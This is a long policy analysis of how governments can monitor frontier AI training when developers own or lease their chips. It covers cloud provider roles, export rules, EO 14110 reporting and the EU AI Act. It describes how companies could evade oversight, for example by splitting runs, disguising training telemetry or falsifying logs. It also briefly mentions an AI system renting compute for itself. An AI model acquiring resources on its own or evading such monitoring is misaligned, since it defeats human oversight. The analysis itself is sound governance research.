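*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) noted that the federal powers to restrict cloud access did not apply to risks from domestically developed models. It suggested that cloud providers should also identify domestic customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. Biden's executive order, then in force, required developers to report large training runs to the Commerce Department, and the providers' records would have let officials check those reports.

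The table compares the 2024 proposal with a rule that kept its definitions of provider and customer but dropped the requirement that the customer be foreign.

| Arrangement | 2024 proposal | Reason | With American customers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI division on its parent's chips, as at Google | Outside | No customer | Still outside |
| Developer on chips it bought, as at Meta | Outside | No provider | Still outside |
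| American developer on a partner-owned cluster, as at Project Rainier | Outside | Customer is American | Covered |
| Developer's own chips in a leased building | Outside | Landlord supplies no computing power | Still outside |
| Leased chips in a leased building, as under Anthropic Direct | Outside | Customer is American, and there may be no provider | Probably outside |
| American subsidiary or joint venture that holds hardware for an American developer | Outside | User is American, or there is no service | Covered if there is a service contract |

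At the end of 2025, the broader rule would have reached nearly all the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, or roughly half of what the five frontier labs used, and missed most of the rest. But if Anthropic moved a training run from Amazon's cloud to the same number of chips leased directly, the rule might no longer cover it. California's SB 1047 had the same weakness, because its identification duty also depended on a customer using someone else's cluster. Only a rule that counted a company's internal use as a service, as Heim and colleagues recommend, would avoid this problem.

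Federal officials would also need the legal power to write such a rule. The 2024 proposal relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats from abroad. i2Coalition expressed "significant doubt" that the act allows Commerce to regulate dealings entirely among US persons. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, likewise argued that Commerce would exceed its authority by making providers collect and keep information on such dealings.

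Both groups were objecting to a draft that affects Americans only incidentally. A provider must question every applicant to find out who is foreign, and i2Coalition argued that providers could trust the answers only if they verified everyone. The bureau seemed wary of letting providers keep this information, and asked for comments on whether they should have to delete the details of accounts that turned out to be wholly American. The trade groups have an interest in lighter rules, but their legal argument would be much stronger against a rule aimed at American customers. Congress could avoid this legal problem by passing a new law, and a state legislature doesn't depend on the federal emergency powers.

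Cost is a weaker objection. i2Coalition cited a survey in which banks put the cost of a single customer review at $500 to $4,500, far above Commerce's estimate of $39. That would be a serious burden for a provider with millions of small accounts, but it would hardly matter for a customer as large as Anthropic. A rule that applied only above a high compute threshold would require very few reviews.

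### Everyone already knows who the large developers are

One might object that the gap is harmless because the companies that train frontier models are publicly known. Few companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and newspapers and securities filings name those companies and many of their suppliers. Heim and colleagues also expect any one provider to have few customers with access to enough compute for a frontier model.

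The objection is right about identity. If Amazon had to collect Anthropic's address and proof of incorporation, the government would learn nothing useful. Identity checks are more useful when the customer is a newcomer or a front company. Egan and Heim even suggested that these checks could stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself. But the developers that own the most hardware are among the best-known companies in the world.

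A company's name doesn't reveal what it is running, where, or on what scale. Google DeepMind is well known, yet Epoch AI's estimate of its compute ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If DeepMind had used half of its chips for one 90-day training run, at 40% of their peak speed, the run would have taken about 1.6 × 10^27 operations at the bottom of Epoch's range and 3.9 × 10^27 at the top. The uncertainty is even larger than this because outsiders can't tell whether half is a realistic share.

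The location of training is also uncertain. Companies announce many of their largest campuses, but an announcement doesn't show whether a campus is used to train models or to answer users' questions. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they considered enough for a large training run at the time. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and the exact number was unknown.

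A cloud provider can answer some of these questions about a customer, even a famous one. It knows where the customer's machines are, and its billing records give a rough estimate of the compute used. Heim and colleagues explain that it can refine this estimate using counters built into the chips, the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. They think providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from running a finished model, without reading the customer's code.

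A provider can't normally tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing hardware will eventually let customers prove these things without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

The 2024 proposal already separates identity checks, which establish who customers are, from training reports, which cover what they train. A training report on Anthropic or OpenAI would be informative even though both companies are well known. If lawmakers extend the rules to American customers, they will therefore gain much more from the training reports than from the identity checks.

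Neither extension would cover Google's training on its own chips. Google could report its own runs, and it has better data on them than any cloud provider has on its customers. But Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may be unreliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they do. An official could check Anthropic's account of its training on Amazon's chips against Amazon's usage records, but Google holds all the usage records for training on its own chips.

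## What does a government lose when a developer supplies its own computing power?

A developer that owns its chips knows how much it uses them, but no supplier can give the government that information or stop the work. A company that rents chips to a developer can do both, because it records how much the developer uses them and can switch them off.

### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles in regulating AI. As securers, they protect models and data from theft with guards, locks, firewalls and up-to-date software. As record keepers, they log who used their machines and how much. As verifiers, they check customers' claims, such as whether a supposed set of small experiments was really one large training run. As enforcers, they restrict a customer's access after a violation.

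Providers already keep most of these records for billing. Verification takes more effort, and Heim and colleagues compare it to a selective tax audit. If officials had credible evidence that someone had trained a powerful model without reporting it, they could ask the provider to check. The provider could enforce the rules without cutting the customer off, by slowing its access, reducing its number of chips, or withholding them until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

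Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty. A provider could keep most of its records to itself until officials had legal grounds to ask for them.

### What a provider can see without reading code

The table shows what providers could observe in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
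|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Cluster measurements: power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines work together, and on what kind of task | Yes, but probably with slower results |
| Chip measurements: how busy the processors and memory are | Some do | The amount and kind of work | Yes, but probably with slower results |
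| Code, training data and settings | No | Exactly what the customer is doing | The customer controls it |

A large training run has a recognizable pattern of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a large run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, with regular traffic among the chips and little to the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, has to communicate with the outside world constantly. The network layout helps measure scale because it shows which machines are linked and could have worked on the same run.

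Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well basic chip measurements separate training from other work. Once a second, they recorded nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and other tasks such as cryptocurrency mining. Their software was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. When they disguised training in ways that were new to the software, its accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. They used at most eight chips at once, so the results might differ on a frontier cluster.

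Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. A provider would therefore have to follow up on a warning, for instance by asking the customer to explain the work.

A cloud provider's ordinary business records can also reveal how a customer uses its services. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Smith (2025) told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had investigated without opening any of the customer's files. Microsoft's own records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and the company disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft thus acted as record keeper, verifier and enforcer. But the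 newspaper article prompted the review, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

### When provider and developer are the same company

A government loses least in security. A company that has spent heavily on a model has good reason to protect it from theft, and Google also draws on its experience running a large cloud business. Training in-house also means that fewer outsiders get near the machines. However, no separate company sets minimum security standards for the developer. That loss is modest because, according to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers' usual protections are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

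Most of the records also survive, because an owner needs measurements of power, traffic and chip activity to keep its cluster running. But it doesn't need invoices, which are useful evidence because the buyer and the seller each have a copy and a reason to correct mistakes. Without a record-keeping law, a company can define its internal projects as it likes and delete the logs when it no longer needs them. The main record held by someone else is the electricity bill, which shows how much power the site used but not what it was used for.

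Verification becomes much harder, because a company can move chips in its own data center between projects without signing a contract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates identifying training by the number of chips a job uses as unlikely to work where there is effectively one customer, because that customer could split a large job into smaller, innocent-looking ones. A government would face the same problem domestically with any company that controls a whole site.

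The owner also controls the measuring equipment. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer can change its own software but not the host's system, which takes the readings. An owner could turn off the readings or falsify them. To rely on the readings, a regulator would need chips with built-in protection against tampering.

Another possibility is a power meter that the owner can't touch. During training, chips repeatedly compute and then exchange results, so a site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. The false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean about three false alarms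 a day at a site checked continuously.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding training. The most effective method, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, hiding also required roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

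These results make outside monitoring look feasible, but they come from simulated power data rather than a real data center. Other computing work with a similar pattern of power use can also cause false alarms. Someone would also have to install the meter, and a company has no commercial reason to agree to that.

The government can no longer rely on a cloud provider to enforce its rules. A developer that owns its cluster has no account for a provider to close, and everyone who could shut the cluster down works for the developer or its contractors.

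### Partners with a stake in the developer

Many developers fall between these two cases. They use chips owned by another company, but that company has invested in them or earns a great deal from their business. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They propose more outside scrutiny of such pairs, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly rules to keep the two companies independent.

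Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A supplier that withheld the chips would be unlikely to receive full payment, so any of the four would have to weigh the revenue it could lose before reporting a suspicion that might be wrong.

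A close partner may also know more about a developer than an ordinary provider would. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, notes that cloud partners have access to sensitive information, including a developer's methods, finances and usage figures. It also notes that the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, which would make a threat to withdraw chips more serious. So a partner like Amazon may be well placed to notice a violation but reluctant to act on it.

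Providers that compete with the developer may be too eager to withdraw its computing power. After SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. SpaceX may not need one. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to Musk, SpaceX can use the deal's 90-day cancellation clause after the first 180 days. SpaceX would also benefit if Anthropic, a rival to its own lab, lost the chips. A government that gave providers an enforcement role would have to define when they could use it and let developers appeal.

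Even a partner with a conflict of interest is better than no second party. Amazon has its own lawyers and records, and it would face penalties if it lied to investigators. Hiding a training run at Project Rainier would require people at two companies to keep the secret.

### An order to stop a training run

Suppose officials want to stop a training run because an early version of the model has shown dangerous hacking skills. This example assumes a new law lets them do so, since Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the government would need new powers to halt domestic training through providers.

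SpaceX's two sites near Memphis show the difference between renting computing power and owning it. Suppose Anthropic is doing a large training run at Colossus 1, which it rents, and SpaceX's own lab is doing one at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has a capacity of more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

At Colossus 1, officials could send the order to Anthropic and a copy to SpaceX. Anthropic's engineers could end the run with a few commands. If they refused, SpaceX could block Anthropic's access or turn off the machines, although this would also stop any other work Anthropic was doing there, including answering customers' questions.

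SpaceX could then help confirm that the run had ended. If Anthropic left the chips idle, the site's power use would drop sharply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the idle level at 20–25%, or roughly 60 to 75 megawatts for a site this size. Power can drop toward that level for a few seconds in normal operation, so SpaceX would have to watch for longer than that. If Anthropic used the chips to serve customers instead, power might stay high, and SpaceX would have to check the traffic between machines to see whether training had stopped.

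SpaceX couldn't confirm that Anthropic had abandoned the model. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so Anthropic could copy them to Amazon's or Google's chips and continue there. SpaceX might notice a large transfer of data leaving the site, but to stop the training, officials would also have to send the order to Anthropic's other suppliers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information to catch developers who split a run among them.

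At Colossus 2, SpaceX would receive the order as both developer and owner. Its engineers could end the run just as quickly as Anthropic's. But if SpaceX refused, officials would have no cloud provider to turn to. They could go to court or try to have the electricity cut off. Cutting the power would also shut down everything else at the site, and it might not work if the site had its own generators.

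SpaceX would also be the main source of evidence that it had obeyed. Its logs would show whether the run had ended, but it could edit them. The electricity company would see any large drop in power use, but there might be none if SpaceX gave the chips another task. A meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues propose could help tell the two tasks apart. So could inspectors if they had a right to enter, as they might under a facility license. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on SpaceX's statements or on an employee willing to contradict them.

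### Would it be simpler to order the developer directly?

Officials already know the few companies that train frontier models, so involving a cloud provider may seem unnecessary. An order to the developer is also more precise, because the developer knows which job to stop. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a provider to cut off a whole account, but not to single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data.

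A direct government order can work quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It disagreed with the decision but complied. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the order's legal force seems to have mattered more than the government's ability to contact the company.

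Pressure through business partners worked less well that year. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. A government lawyer later conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. The Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could still work with Anthropic on non-defense projects, according to Fortune (2026). An order to a supplier needs as clear a legal basis as an order to the developer, and the supplier may have reasons to interpret it narrowly.

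A direct order is therefore the better first step for stopping a known training run, whoever owns the chips. But the June order was unusually easy to check, because any customer could see that the two models were gone. A training run has no customers. Officials may not know that it exists, and they can't tell from outside whether it has ended.

A large American company is unlikely to defy a lawful order openly. It could more easily obey in part, by ending the named run and then continuing training from the saved weights under another project's name. If the company rented its chips, the provider's records might expose this, but if it owned them, officials would need evidence from a source the company doesn't control.

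## Do the US export rules of 2026 cover companies' own data centers?

Export controls apply to the chips themselves, whether or not anyone rents them out. A supplier that sends advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers needs a license from the Commerce Department, even if the buyer will only train its own models on them. In November 2026 the department extended these controls to large-scale renting. The rules now cover most ways for a Chinese company to use American chips abroad, including in its own data center. They require much less of an American company, and nothing if it keeps its chips in the United States.

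### Why renting did not count as exporting

American export rules apply when an item leaves the United States (an export), moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Renting a chip over the internet doesn't obviously involve any of these, because the chip stays where it is.

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. It reaffirmed this opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also didn't count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided that the foreigner couldn't download the program or obtain its code.

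This meant that a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally sell to it without a license. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, counted this among the "loopholes" that China had exploited for years.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already follow it, although the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it carries the bureau's name, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

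Its main addition is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from a listed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip power, in one data center or several linked ones. The listed countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

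According to Morrison Foerster, the supplier must have this "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. As under the 2024 proposal, a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. The bureau also expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. Unlike the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, this form of customer identification is in force. But once a supplier has established that neither the customer nor anyone who owns or controls it is from a listed country, it has little reason under section 744.24 to ask what the customer is training.

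The rule applies to computing power provided "to or for" a company from a listed country, directly or indirectly. "To" covers an ordinary cloud customer in Beijing. "For" appears to cover intermediaries, such as a Singaporean firm that rents chips, trains a model on a Chinese developer's behalf and hands over the weights.

Unlike the 2024 proposal, this wording also doesn't depend on an account or a sale of cloud services. If a Chinese company ran its own data center in Malaysia, the computing power would still be for a Chinese company. So on a natural reading, the November rule avoids the gap that leaves in-house training outside customer-identification rules.

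A data center may need a license long after its chips arrive. Suppose one in Thailand buys chips to serve Japanese companies and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold. The bureau treats this change of use as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This lets the bureau regulate large-scale renting without declaring all cloud computing to be an export.

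A company can't avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers that contain American chips for its data center. Export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption isn't available here.

### Exempt uses and existing customers

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The bureau considers them less of a security threat. This exemption could cover a lot of computing. Recommender systems use about half of Meta's computing power, and a large Chinese social media company may have similar needs.

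The exemption is also hard to enforce, because chips used to recommend videos can usually train a language model too. A data center operator relying on the exemption would need a way to check that its customer used the chips only for the exempt purpose.

Data centers that were already supplying companies from listed countries above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This could limit their supply of new chips, but it does not immediately require them to switch off the ones they have.

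The operators of these data centers may also have to defend what they did before the rule. Many could have relied on the 2009 opinion, but Morrison Foerster says the bureau now makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access.

### Owning and renting for a Chinese company

The bureau restricted Chinese companies' purchases of chips abroad three years before it restricted their rentals. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country. They need one even when a Chinese company's subsidiary is buying the chips for a data center in another country, such as Singapore.

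In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, for the most powerful chips, folded this headquarters test into a new worldwide license requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and some exporters asked whether the headquarters test still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. The bureau added that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using their existing chips "until further notice".

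Before November 2026, a Chinese company could freely rent a cluster in Malaysia, but to own the same cluster it would have needed a supplier with an export license. Customer-identification rules have the opposite effect, because they apply to renting computing power but not to owning it.

The November rule narrows the difference between owning and renting but doesn't remove it. A Chinese company generally needs a license for a purchase of any size but doesn't need one for a rental below the threshold. A license to buy is also harder to get. The bureau presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies outside China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), whereas it considers large rentals case by case.

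### Chips for data centers inside China

A Chinese company may have a better chance of getting some chips for a data center in China than for one in Singapore, where the licensing policy is now less favorable. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sent from the United States to China. The change covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100.

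Among other conditions, a seller must certify that the buyer will use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep out prohibited users, such as military organizations and companies on US blacklists. The seller must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

If the buyer is a cloud company, the seller must verify that the buyer will not give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license without the bureau's permission. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

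Under these conditions, if a Chinese developer wanted its own cluster, the bureau would know who the buyer was and what kind of chips it was getting. The application must also describe the site's physical security. But the customer checks mainly cover outsiders with remote access, so a developer that used all the chips itself might have no such users to report. Baker McKenzie's list of conditions includes no duty to report individual training runs.

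### Owning and renting for an American company

An American company can send chips to its own data center in many countries, such as Norway, without a license. The November rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries, meaning that chips could end up with people who are not allowed to buy them. But the rule exempts chips going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipments.

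The exclusion applies only to those five countries. The bureau also restored older license requirements for several other groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Even an American company would generally need a license to equip its own data center there, so the bureau can question the company before the chips arrive.

American cloud companies must also follow section 744.24. One with a data center in Malaysia could import chips under the exclusion, but it would still need a license to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold. If the customer were American, neither it nor the cloud company would need a license for the rental.

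The table compares the two companies' positions in December 2026, assuming that no special exception applies.

| Arrangement | Company headquartered in China | Company headquartered in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips for a data center in its own country | License needed; case-by-case review for some chips | No license |
| Buys chips for a data center in Malaysia | License needed; presumption of denial | No license, but reports on shipments |
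| Buys chips for a data center in Norway | License needed; presumption of denial | No license or shipment reports |
| Rents a large cluster in Malaysia | License needed; case-by-case review | No license for the rental |
| Rents a large cluster in the United States | Apparently no license | No license |

### What the shipment reports would reveal

Accounts differ on who must file the reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says American companies must file them monthly to qualify for the exclusion. Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. The American company and the exporter would often be the same, since an American developer that sends chips to its own site is the exporter. If a server manufacturer shipped the chips instead, the manufacturer would have to report under Morrison Foerster's reading.

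To support the exclusion, a report would have to identify an American recipient. A report that also gave the type and number of chips would be much more useful. For example, if reports showed a developer receiving 20,000 H100s in Malaysia every month for five months, officials could add these up to 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run.

Even so, they would not know whether the developer had put the chips in one cluster or spread them over several buildings. They also could not tell from shipments whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. The total would also leave out any chips that reached Malaysia before the reporting began.

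The reports could also omit the company using the chips. If Amazon sent chips to its own data center in Singapore and rented them to Anthropic, a report on the shipment might name only Amazon. Officials would have to ask Amazon who was using the chips, as they would with a cluster in Indiana.

### Why training inside the United States is untouched

An American company that installs chips in the United States does not export them, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country. Google therefore needs no license under these rules to train Gemini in an American data center, and it has no shipments to report. The same is true whether a developer owns its chips, leases them or rents them from a cloud company. The rules do not cover Project Rainier in Indiana, SpaceX's clusters near Memphis or the Stargate campus in Texas, as long as their chips stay in the country and serve American developers.

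Even a Chinese company could apparently rent a large cluster in Texas without triggering section 744.24. The section covers data centers "wherever located", but it requires a license only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips, and the bureau says the section is aimed at overseas data centers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered this rental.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer to regulating what American companies train at home. It created a separate export category for the weights of certain advanced models, so a developer could have needed permission to send them abroad even if it had trained the model on its own chips. It would not have needed permission to train the model. The government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 the bureau removed the category along with most of the rest of the rule.

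The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill is not known to have become law by December. It would extend the Commerce Department's export powers to foreigners who use controlled chips over a network, which could include a Chinese company renting chips in Texas. Those powers would still not cover an American company training on its own chips there, because it would not be giving a foreigner access.

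## Which laws have reached training on a company's own hardware?

During 2024, the US government could ask a company about training on its own chips in Texas or Tennessee. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained very large models and from anyone who held a very large computing cluster, whether or not they rented it out. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now cover in-house training. They apply to a model's developer regardless of who owns the chips, but they require very little information about the chips.

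### Reports on models and clusters under Executive Order 14110

The cloud-computing part of Biden's 2023 order, *EO 14110*, covered only foreign customers, but sections 4.2(a) and (b) had no such limit. The order directed Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, the most capable models. A company had to describe its current and planned training, state who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how it kept both secure. It also had to supply the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

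Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, model reports were required for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Cluster reports were required under the same peak speed and network conditions as in the order's cloud section.

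Because the order used the word "possess," it covered most of the cases that customer-identification rules miss when a company owns its hardware. Google would have had to report both its Gemini training and its clusters. At Project Rainier, Anthropic would have had to report the training and Amazon the cluster. If the order had still been in force when Anthropic began leasing chips directly, Anthropic, the leasing company, or both would have had to report them.

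Officials could then have compared the models a developer trained against the machines it had available. But the order didn't expressly require developers to report which cluster they had used for each run, so officials might have had to ask.

Commerce took its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents direct industry toward national defense. The act lets the government require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's books and premises to study whether American industry can support that defense. A company that willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. Because the act concerns domestic industry, Commerce didn't have to point to a foreign customer or threat, as it did for the cloud rules.

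Neither section let Commerce approve, delay or stop a training run.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce tried to make the reports routine with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department argued that military suppliers would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know which companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and secure. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, also wanted to limit the risk that foreign adversaries would misuse the models.

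Under the proposal, a US company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster it was acquiring or developing, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

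For most frontier runs, this schedule would have given officials months of warning, because developers need time to assemble so many chips. But a company that already owned 100,000 H100s could decide on April 20 to start a run in May, pass 10^26 operations in about a month, and finish before the next notice was due on July 15.

The bureau also changed the definition of a large cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. A company could therefore no longer avoid the duty by spreading a cluster over several buildings if the links between them met the minimum speed.

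The draft applied to companies organized under American law, so it might not have covered a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the operative text of the rule referred to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one, which might not have included clusters that a company already had. The draft's list of topics for the bureau's questions dealt only with models. The bureau said the list was not exhaustive, so it could still have asked where a cluster was.

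The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a trivial amount of work for any company that can afford a frontier training run.

The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store such sensitive information, and where to set the thresholds. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposed expanding the rule to include a confidential channel for employees to report concerns, fuller reports on safety tests, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The channel would have given officials a source inside companies that train on their own machines, where there is no cloud provider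 to question.

Opponents of the order objected to its legal basis more than to the paperwork. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI", and critics argued that Congress had not meant a law about defense production to support general oversight of AI. The objection has some force, because the act plainly allows surveys of industry but less clearly supports permanent reporting on the safety of commercial products. Commerce answered that defense suppliers would build those products into their equipment.

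### What Commerce collected before the order was revoked

Before the rule was in place, Commerce sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most capable models. The Federal Register notice refers to companies that had already submitted complete answers. The answers were confidential under the Defense Production Act, and the public doesn't know which companies replied or what they disclosed.

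The bureau said the survey went to model developers, so a company that owned a large cluster but built no frontier models may never have received it. Commerce might therefore have had better information in 2024 about Google, which would have been an obvious recipient, than about a specialist cloud company with a similar cluster.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect the reports. The proposed rule had not become final by then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* entry (2024) listed it as unfinished in November, and no final rule is known to have followed. A later president could order similar reports under the same act, though Congress has to renew most of it every few years.

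The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says Trump's order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but stops short of licensing or requiring clearance before release. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the review framework behind the order was confidential and urged Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether companies are asked about their clusters.

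### The EU AI Act's notification duty

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The duties apply wherever the company is based and whoever owns the chips. Google has the same duties for a model trained on its own chips in Iowa as Anthropic has for one trained on Amazon's chips in Indiana.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak would pass it in about three days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate their computing power in advance.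 In principle, the Commission should therefore hear about many models while they are still in training.

The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, so it will normally give the amount of compute, but it doesn't have to name the data center. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the number of operations, the training time and the energy the model consumed. Officials could use these figures to estimate the rough size of a site. For example, a run that used 97 gigawatt-hours over 96 days drew about 42 megawatts on average, roughly what 30,000 H100s would need with their cooling and supporting equipment. The figures would not reveal where the chips were or who owned them. The Commission could ask, because the Act also lists "other relevant details" of the training and lets officials request further information.

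The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, had said information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory then. The Commission can evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers. The Act doesn't expressly allow the Commission to enter a data center or stop a training run.

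These powers are strong when a company wants to sell its model in Europe. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* describes the Act as requiring companies to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. If a company trains a model for its own use, there may be no sale for the Commission to block.

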